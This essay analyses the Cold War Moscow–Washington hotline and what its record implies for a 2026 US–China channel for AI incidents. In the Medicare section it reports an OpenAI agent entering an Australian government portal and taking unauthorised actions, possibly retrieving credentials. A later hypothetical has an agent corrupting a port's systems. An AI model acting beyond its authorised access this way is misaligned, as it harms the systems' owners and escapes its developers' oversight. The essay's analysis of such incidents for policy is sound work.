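The texts from 1967 and 1973 show that leaders used the Moscow–Washington teleprinters in acute situations. The German historian Bernd Greiner takes the symbolic view further in DW's *Ukraine war* (2023), where he describes the line as a signal to reassure the world and wrongly says that leaders never used the teleprinters in such a situation.

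Prestige helps explain why governments want hotlines, but it explains less about how Johnson and Kosygin used theirs. Neither leader published the messages during the war. Moscow revealed on 8 June that the two were in contact over the line, a day after the White House had declined to say so. Simon and Simon think the Soviets wanted to reassure their allies and the public. The line could therefore serve as a public symbol while the messages themselves stayed private.

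### How a hotline might create trust

Simon and Simon offered the most developed theory of the hotline in their 2020 article. They start from a gap in the other accounts, which do not explain why the recipient would believe a message, however fast or emphatic it is. Enemies who distrust each other's letters have no obvious reason to believe the same words from a teleprinter.

Simon and Simon trace the hotline's symbolic meaning to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Khrushchev had falsely promised Kennedy that he would not put missiles in Cuba, which discredited the diplomatic channels that had carried his promises. The two men then settled the crisis through an agreement that each had to trust the other to carry out. Khrushchev wrote that carrying it out would indicate whether they could trust each other on other matters. The two governments negotiated the hotline in the following months. In Simon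 and Simon's account, later leaders inherited it as a symbol of one limited belief, that neither side wanted to start a nuclear war.

The rest of the theory comes from role theory in sociology, which studies how people act according to the part they think a situation calls for. A leader who uses the hotline in a crisis stops acting as a suspicious rival and writes as if he trusted the other leader, which invites the other to do the same. Sociologists call this altercasting, which means changing one's own role to change someone else's. If the other leader accepts, both can share information and ask for help without suspecting a trick in every sentence. Nothing enforces the arrangement, and it breaks down if the leaders' actions keep contradicting their words.

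Simon and Simon define trust as accepting vulnerability to another person because you expect them to mean well. They don't require the feeling to be sincere, since in their view a leader who acts as if he trusts someone behaves the same way as one who really does.

They expect the hotline to create trust only under three conditions:

- Both leaders see the situation as a crisis.
- The exchange stays private and strictly between the leaders, because an audience at home rewards suspicion.
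- Personal trust between them is weak or failing. Leaders who already trust each other can write through the embassy.

The last condition seems to conflict only partly with a 2014 Chatham House report, quoted by Miller, which concluded that hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end". Both accounts require each leader to believe that the other wants to avoid a war, but Simon and Simon think that using the hotline can create this belief.

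To test the theory, they searched letters and minutes for words such as "crisis" and "dangerous", and press records for leaks. They judged personal trust by whether each leader thought the other competent, honest, well-meaning and likeable. They then checked the messages for signs of trust (hope, compromise, explanations and requests for help) and distrust (anger, threats, withholding information and monitoring the other side). They did not expect perfect consistency and asked which of the two dominated.

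Johnson and Kosygin had little personal trust in each other in June 1967. American aircraft had bombed North Vietnam in February 1965 while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi, and he did not agree to correspond privately with Johnson until February 1967. In his letter of 27 May, he held Johnson personally responsible for any Israeli attack. On 5 June he used the hotline to write of "the duty of all great powers" to end the fighting, and Johnson answered with almost the same phrase. Simon and Simon see this as a successful change of roles. It lasted until Soviet doubts about Johnson returned because Israel had not stopped fighting. Even after Kosygin's threat on 10 June, Johnson kept up a trusting tone, and Kosygin returned to it.

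The pattern in 1973 was different because Nixon and Brezhnev had a good relationship when the war began. On this account, they did not need the hotline until the failed ceasefire damaged that relationship. Brezhnev complained over the hotline on 23 October but added that he believed Nixon would do everything to carry out their agreement. He used it again on 26 October, after Nixon had described one of Brezhnev's letters at a press conference, because it was the only channel he still expected to stay confidential.

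### Problems with the trust theory

The superpowers avoided a clash in both wars, so the two cases can show only what crises that ended well had in common. The same behaviour might have appeared in a crisis that ended badly. Simon and Simon acknowledge this and defend their choice as suitable for an early stage of research, when the aim is to identify possible causes. But they left out December 1971, which is harder for their argument to explain. When Nixon and Kissinger chose the hotline that month, they talked about urgency and a public record, which does not sound like an effort to invite trust. Simon and Simon could reply that the exchange did not meet their privacy condition, since Kissinger thought the message might become public.

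Some signs of whether the two leaders trusted each other are ambiguous. On 10 June 1967, Johnson asked Kosygin to confirm that he had used his influence with Syria. This could be a sign of trust, if Johnson was requesting information, or of distrust, if he was monitoring Kosygin.

Trust is also hard to tell from ordinary cooperation. Two leaders who feared war and wanted the same ceasefire might have sent much the same messages without trusting each other. Simon and Simon reply that cooperation can also come from coercion or from a gamble on shared interests, so they looked at feelings, wording and behaviour together. They add that their method does not label everything as trust, because it classes Kosygin's threat as an attempt at cooperation based on distrust. This is a fair answer about the threat, but it is less convincing for the friendlier messages, because if acting as though the leaders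 trusted each other counts as trust, a gamble on shared interests would probably look the same in the written record.

Brezhnev's letter of 24 October 1973 also fits the theory poorly. He knew the situation was a crisis, and his doubts about Nixon had grown since the day before, so the theory suggests that he should have used the hotline, but he almost certainly sent the letter through the embassy. Simon and Simon say that he still trusted Nixon enough to expect a sympathetic reading. But the theory can fit almost any choice of channel if lost trust explains why he used the hotline on the 23rd and the 26th and remaining trust explains why he avoided it on the 24th.

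Simon and Simon's 2020 theory also conflicts with their earlier work. The theory requires both sides to have seen the hotline as a symbol of trust, but in 2017 they concluded that the Soviet leaders gave it no special significance in June 1967. Politburo records might show which reading is right, but Simon and Simon had few Soviet sources. Their statements about urgency also differ, though both can be true. In 2017 they wrote that Kosygin's first message lacked urgency and was probably meant as a diversion, while in 2020 they wrote that he and his colleagues had approached the hotline with "burning urgency". The first statement describes the text and the second describes the men, a contrast they noted in 2017.

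Simon and Simon returned to the subject in 2024, studying Carter's six exchanges. None concerned a confrontation that could have led to nuclear war between the superpowers, so the theory predicts that the hotline would not create trust. The two researchers each coded the messages for feelings of trust and distrust, then settled their few disagreements by discussion.

| Subject | Private? | Cooperative aim? | Tone |
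|---|---|---|---|
| Arms talks, 1977 | Yes | Yes | Hopeful from Carter; Brezhnev answered by another route |
| Lebanon, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Warm on both sides |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Yes | No | Suspicious on both sides |
| Cuba, 1979 | Yes | No | Warm from Carter, angry from Brezhnev |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | No | No | Angry on both sides |
| Poland, 1980 | No | No | Mixed from Carter; Brezhnev did not answer |

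They conclude that leaders cannot rely on the hotline to settle their differences outside emergencies. The table only partly supports this. The exchange about Lebanon was warm and cooperative even though there was no superpower crisis, and the four subjects with the least friendly messages were those on which the leaders did not want to cooperate. Shared interests explain the tone of these messages about as well as the trust theory does.

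### What would have happened without the line

The *Liberty* exchange of 8 June 1967 is the strongest evidence that the hotline had an effect, because the hotline message reached Kosygin before his embassy's report did. It is uncertain how much later that report would have arrived, but an exchange through the American embassy three days earlier had taken more than four hours. Without the hotline, Soviet commanders might have spent part of the day guessing why American aircraft were flying towards Egypt. But the aircraft were already on their way back, so a clash would have been unlikely anyway.

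On 10 June Kosygin could have sent his threat through either embassy. At the pace of messages on 5 June, a single exchange through an embassy would have taken longer than the three hours and ten minutes in which he and Johnson exchanged six messages over the hotline. By then the fighting was dying down. Israel had taken the heights it wanted, and Washington had been pressing it to stop since the previous night. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the level-headed reaction of American officials, who could have reacted as calmly to a letter.

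Johnson's quick replies may still have kept Kosygin from acting in the meantime, though Kosygin may have decided to drop the threat before he read the first reply. The hotline also brought his threat to Washington sooner. It might have arrived when the fighting was nearly over if he had sent it through a slower channel.

Among the main crises, December 1971 provides the weakest evidence that the hotline prevented escalation. The embassy was faster than the hotline, Nixon had already made the same demand through the embassy, and Moscow had begun to press India before he sent his hotline message. Without the hotline, Moscow would have lost little except an extra sign of urgency. India's restraint in the west may have come from Soviet pressure or from its own limited aims, neither of which depended on the hotline.

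In October 1973 the embassy was again at least as fast as the hotline. Nixon could have sent his promise of 23 October through the embassy the same afternoon, and Kissinger was already working on supplies for the Third Army before Brezhnev asked for them on the 26th. The most dangerous exchange, on the night of 24–25 October, probably did not use the hotline. The American alert, Brezhnev's more cautious colleagues and pressure on Israel better explain how it ended. In June 1982 Reagan took ten hours to answer Brezhnev's first message, a time an embassy could have matched.

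Simon and Simon don't claim that trust or the hotline alone settled the wars of 1967 and 1973. They list other explanations that scholars have studied, including deterrence, the balance of forces and the superpowers' control over their allies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes the management of Cold War proxy crises to channels built up over decades, hours rather than seconds to decide, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. It also cites patrons' loose control over their clients as a natural barrier to escalation, presumably because a superpower did not have to treat every act by its rival's client as an act by the rival itself.

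Washington's loose control over Israel also had a drawback, because it made Johnson's and Nixon's assurances to Moscow unreliable. The amount of time leaders had seems more important for judging the hotline. When leaders have several hours to decide, a channel that saves one hour will only occasionally change the result.

### Recent research

No published statistical study or wargame seems to measure what a hotline does. A statistical study would be difficult because leaders used the Moscow–Washington line in only about eleven known episodes during the Cold War. They also chose when to use it, often because the situation was already dangerous, so a simple comparison might make hotlines appear to cause crises. Governments don't have to report when they use a hotline, as Taylor and Bean point out, so researchers cannot be sure of the count.

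Wargame experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame with 580 players to study how new technologies affect the risk of nuclear escalation. They tested whether uncertainty about technology leads players to strike first or to hold back, and whether certainty encourages attacks on the enemy's weapons. The game did not test hotlines, but a similar one could give some groups a direct line and others only ambassadors, then compare how often the two sets of groups escalate. However, players who know that nobody will die may trust a message more easily than a president would.

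Smaller simulations can show how officials reason. BASIC's *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia* (2026) draws on two crisis simulations with Indian and Pakistani participants, held in Bahrain in February 2026. Two simulations are far too few to estimate how much a communication channel lowers the risk of war.

Most other recent work is about why hotlines fail. *To the Point of Failure* (2022), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes political and technical failures in existing hotlines and notes that some nuclear states may have no direct line to their adversaries. According to *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, former Pentagon official David Helvey told one of the institute's workshops that crisis channels don't perform under pressure the way their designers intended. Founders Pledge's *Call Me Maybe*, a preliminary study of hotlines as a way to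 reduce catastrophic risks, finds that the way they are supposed to help is clear but their effectiveness is highly uncertain.

### The costs of writing leader to leader

A hotline can carry messages faster than advisers can help the leaders using it. On 10 June 1967, for example, the KGB's inquiry in Washington came too late to help Kosygin. Miller adds that the line bypasses the normal policy process and can leave most of the government and the armed forces uninformed for a time. Schelling warned of "the mischievous influence of haste". A clear, immediate answer can also be a disadvantage, because an ambiguous one sometimes lets a leader back down without admitting it.

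Simon and Simon point out that when the superpowers settle matters quickly between themselves, their allies may have no chance to be consulted about their own fate. This may sometimes have been useful in 1967, when both superpowers wanted to stop a war that their clients were fighting. But a superpower that excludes a client still needs its cooperation afterwards, and Johnson could not make Israel stop fighting by promising Kosygin that it would.

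A president's assurances also depended on his own officials, as Nixon's promise of 23 October 1973 depended on Kissinger. Simon and Simon conclude from Kissinger's conduct in that war that a president can delegate authority more easily than trust. They think Nixon might have read Brezhnev's letter of 24 October less pessimistically than Kissinger did. They also warn that misplaced trust invites deceit. If the hotline made Brezhnev more willing to believe Nixon's promise, it may also have made him more disappointed the next day.

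Written messages between leaders are a clumsy way to negotiate. In June 1967 the leaders had to leave the ambassadors in New York to agree on the text of the ceasefire. The time difference of seven or eight hours between the two capitals made negotiating harder, because urgent messages arrived when people were asleep. Simon and Simon note that speaking by telephone or video would make bargaining easier but would bring back the danger of careless words.

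Finally, a threat sent over the hotline reaches the other leader at once. An ambassador who delivers a threat can answer questions about it, and officials can consider it before the president has to respond. Kosygin's message of 10 June reached Johnson with a deadline of a few hours and nobody there to explain how serious Moscow was. Using an embassy does not remove this danger, as Brezhnev's letter of 24 October 1973 shows. But a hotline appeals to a government that wants to frighten another leader, and a government can also refuse to answer as a tactic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* (2025) lists coercion and refusal to respond among the ways governments misuse crisis channels.

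## What the record implies for AI crisis channels

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and commentators compared it to the Cold War hotline. An AI crisis channel would be a standing link that governments could use to warn, ask or explain during a dangerous incident involving an AI system. The hotline's record is a reason to build one, but it also suggests that building the link will be easier than using it well. The hotline worked best when a leader explained his own forces' visible movements. A government will often know much less about an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, than Johnson knew about his aircraft carriers.

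### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had just met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, before a state visit by President Xi Jinping. Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

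Xi and President Donald Trump took up the idea at their summit that week. On 25 September the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day, using "AI" instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The two governments also planned another round of AI talks for November. China's foreign ministry said the countries would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

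In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. By early December, there seems to have been no announcement that the channel had opened or that the November talks had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

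The public descriptions of the channel also differ. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of incidents involving a country's own models. Under the second description, Beijing would use the channel to report that a Chinese model had gone wrong, but it is unclear whether Washington could use it to ask if an attack on an American network had come from China. The 1963 hotline memorandum did not define an emergency either, but a president could decide for himself what was urgent enough. A duty officer on a night shift needs a rule for making that decision.

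Economic officials have led the talks so far. China's commerce ministry described the New York discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using those officials was probably the quickest way to get an agreement, since they were already meeting. But tracing an intrusion or stopping a military response would fall to other officials.

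### Who has proposed what

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 workshop report, listed crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports among its suggestions. Now that the two governments have agreed on a channel in principle, writers have turned to what it would need to work.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency arises. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, whose CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing or containing conflicts.

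Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cited the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those.

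LaRoche's point seems more urgent, because two governments that exchanged technical papers for a year without agreeing on what to report would still have to improvise during an incident.

George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought other countries might follow the American and Chinese example. They would have good reason to, because a channel between Washington and Beijing does not help other countries. One well-documented recent case of late notice involved an American agent and an Australian network.

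### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI says it had asked the agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures and took actions the company had not authorised.

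OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November, which show how the time was spent.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the incident | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| OpenAI knows, but the Australian government does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
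| The agency that runs Medicare has the notice, but the prime minister's office does not | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and staff opened it on Friday afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They began to test the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises press reports, adds that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Earlier that month, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the matter.

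People rather than machines caused the delay, as they mostly had on the hotline in June 1967. A line between governments would not have shortened the first 54 days, when there was nobody to send a warning. It could have shortened the next 29 days only if OpenAI had told the American government promptly. It might have saved most of the last nine days, since people at a permanently staffed desk would have known whom to call.

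OpenAI's account also changed after the first notice. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Outsiders still disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Reporters at The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found in archived copies of the portal that its own code sent visitors' queries to a page that required no login, so some of what the agent did may have been ordinary use of the site. By early October, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs.

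### Testing the analogy

The argument for modeling an AI channel on the hotline assumes that two rival governments both want to avoid fighting over an accident. It also assumes that when something alarming happens, the government behind it knows the truth and can quickly say so, and that the other government can check enough of the explanation to believe it and hold back. The exchange about the USS *Liberty* came close to meeting these conditions, because Johnson's own officers commanded the aircraft and Soviet ships were watching the carriers.

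The shared interest still exists, but an accident is harder to tell from a hostile act. CIA analysts saw in 1961 that a single stray missile would not look like a surprise attack. A single intrusion into a computer network might look like a hostile act, because a government that wants to spy on a rival or prepare for sabotage often starts with one quiet intrusion, and a wayward AI agent would produce the same thing. Each side already expects the worst of the other. In November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

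The next step assumes that the sender knows what happened. An agent can act without its developer's knowledge, as OpenAI's did for weeks. If Canberra had asked Washington in July whether an American system had entered the portal, Washington could truthfully have said only that nobody knew. That answer sounds much like an evasion, especially to a government that has just lost a network.

Even when somebody does know, it is likely to be a company. Johnson's messages about Israel, which relied on assurances he could not verify, are a closer parallel than his message about the *Liberty*. A president who repeats a company's account of its own agent takes the same risk. But he has more power over an American company than Johnson had over Israel, because officials can demand logs and may be able to order a shutdown. They can do neither once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers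 that make it work, because anyone can then run the model on their own computers. The government could truthfully say which company had built the model, but not who was using it.

The source of an attack may also be unclear. Everyone in the Mediterranean could see whose aircraft were taking off, but the victim of a network attack may see only that the traffic came through rented servers in a third country. It can then ask its rival about the attack but not accuse it, and the question reveals what the victim has detected and what it has missed. The rival's denial would be worth as little as the CIA analysts had expected Khrushchev's to be. An offer to help trace the attack would be worth more, because the victim could judge the help by its results.

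Finally, an AI agent can do damage in seconds, while even a quick hotline exchange in June 1967 took about half an hour. A channel between people therefore won't prevent the first harm. It can still help afterwards, because the agent may keep going for hours or move to other networks, and because governments don't have to decide quickly whether to retaliate. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If both countries keep to that, there will be time for a message to arrive, but it will come too late if either lets software respond to an attack automatically.

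### An agent in a port's network

Suppose an American company tests an AI agent by asking it to find cheaper freight routes. The agent gets into the scheduling system of a Chinese port and corrupts a database, which stops the cranes. The Chinese navy also uses the port. Technicians trace the traffic to a data centre in Virginia, and officials in Beijing have to consider whether it was an accident, a crime or the opening move of a blockade.

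Suppose too that the company does much better than OpenAI did. Its staff notice the activity after six hours, stop the agent and call Washington. A truthful first message might contain five statements.

| Statement | How Washington would know | What Beijing could check |
|---|---|---|
| An agent run by a named company entered the port's system between two stated times | The company's logs | The port's own logs |
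| The company stopped the agent at a stated time | The company's word, until officials inspect its systems | Whether the traffic has stopped |
| The agent used these addresses, changed these files and exploited this flaw | The company's logs | Nearly all of it |
| No American agency ordered the intrusion or knew of it in advance | Inquiries to the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Almost nothing |
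| We do not yet know whether the agent entered other systems | Nobody knows yet | Its own networks, with the details above |

The message should also name an engineer the Chinese technicians can call and give a time for the next report. It should not say that the agent took no data, or that nothing like this can happen again. Such assurances can quickly prove false, as OpenAI's changing account of the credentials shows, and one false statement would cast doubt on the rest of the message.

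Beijing would care most about the fourth statement, which it could not check. The technical details in the third give some reason to believe it, because a government that was attacking the port would be reluctant to explain how it had got in and so let technicians close the gap. The details make this message more credible, roughly as the Soviet ships did for Johnson's, but they are weaker evidence, since a determined attacker could reveal one way in and keep another.

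No single office could write all five statements. The company has the logs but cannot speak for the government. A cybersecurity agency could check the technical part, but it could not write the fourth statement because its staff would not know what the country's spies were doing. A senior official could write it, but only after asking every agency capable of such an operation and getting honest answers, which might take most of a day.

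Two messages would therefore be better. The technical one could go out within an hour, with a plain notice that a statement about the government's role would follow. It would still have to reach the right people quickly, which Kohler's telephone call about the *Liberty* did not. If the first warning went to a Chinese computer emergency team and stayed there overnight, as OpenAI's email did at Services Australia, the officers deciding whether to alert the fleet would not know about it.

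Beijing could also start the exchange, perhaps with a question, because the port's operators would notice the stopped cranes hours before the company noticed what its agent was doing. Washington could promise to search, ask for the addresses involved and pass them to the large American AI and cloud companies. This would probably find the agent sooner than waiting for its developer to notice, which is a good reason to let the victim of an incident use the channel as well as the country whose model caused it.

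### Three designs

Governments could build the channel between leaders, between technical agencies, or between permanent offices that exchange routine notices.

| Design | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | Denying that a government ordered an attack; asking the other side to hold back its forces | Leaders know little in the first hours, and any message looks like a crisis |
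| Line between technical agencies | Stopping an incident that is still under way and tracing its source | Technicians cannot speak for the armed forces and may not reach those who can |
| Routine notification | Telling the other side about planned tests and exercises | Nobody can give notice of an accident before it happens |

The third design follows the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handle routine notices separately from the leaders' line. Such notices work best for events a government plans and can describe in advance, such as a missile test. The closest equivalents for AI might be a large exercise in which AI agents attack practice networks, or the results of tests on a new model. Bessent expects the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, and permanent offices would be well suited to that.

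An AI incident will usually start as a technical puzzle, so the line between agencies looks like the best place to begin. It would need operators on duty around the clock in both countries and a rule, agreed in advance, for when they must alert a senior official. The leaders' line would then carry only messages that must come from the leaders themselves. Routine notices would keep the agency operators in practice, as test messages did for the hotline's crews. Such notices are perhaps the most useful form of the habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues recommend.

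The drawback of this arrangement is that every handover takes time and technicians may hesitate to raise a false alarm with a minister. The threshold for waking somebody should probably be low at first. OpenAI used its own thresholds for disclosure and did not explain them. It did not tell one Australian health institute about its agents' activity until 24 September, on the grounds that the agents seemed to have reached only public data. The company made that judgement alone, though it may have been reasonable.

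### Is a cheap channel worth having?

The argument for the hotline as cheap insurance also applies to AI crisis channels. As an illustration with invented figures, if a channel costs $20 million a year and a serious confrontation between the United States and China would cost $1 trillion, the channel pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a confrontation by one in 50,000. It could do so even if it went unused for decades.

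By the same arithmetic, a channel that raised the risk by one in 50,000 would not be worth having even if it were free, so it matters whether a channel could do harm.

An AI crisis channel might do harm if messages go unanswered. Brezhnev never replied to Carter's message about Poland in 1980. In February 2023 the Pentagon reported that China's defence minister had declined a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that has relied on a channel may take silence as a sign of guilt or of preparations for war. Silence is a serious problem when a government asks a question, but less so when it sends a warning. If Washington sends Beijing the network addresses an AI agent is using, Chinese technicians can block them whether or not anyone replies. The two governments could also agree that operators will acknowledge every message within minutes, without committing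 their leaders to an answer. The sender would then know that the message had arrived, even if the other leader chose not to reply.

A channel can also carry threats and lies, as the hotline carried Kosygin's threat over Syria. Governments have plenty of other ways to threaten a rival, so a new channel adds little danger there. Deception is more worrying, because an attacker could report its own operation as an accident and delay the response while it did more damage. A receiver can protect itself by judging a notice by its technical details and by continuing to defend its networks whatever the message says. The receiver would probably catch a government that tried this repeatedly, and a rival can stop believing a government's assurances altogether, as Andropov had with American ones by late October 1973. But no design can rule out the possibility that the first lie will succeed.

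Critics can also object that a channel lets governments look responsible while they avoid harder commitments, since it obliges neither country to test a model, limit an agent or pay for damage. This lack of obligation may be part of its appeal in Washington. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The hotline's history is mildly reassuring. Washington and Moscow reached further agreements after it was set up, including the one on nuclear accidents in 1971, though they might have done so without it.

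A stronger reply is that an AI channel can't work without at least one harder commitment. Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, so each would have to require its companies to monitor their AI agents closely and report serious incidents within hours. The critics will be right if Washington and Beijing open the channel without this requirement.
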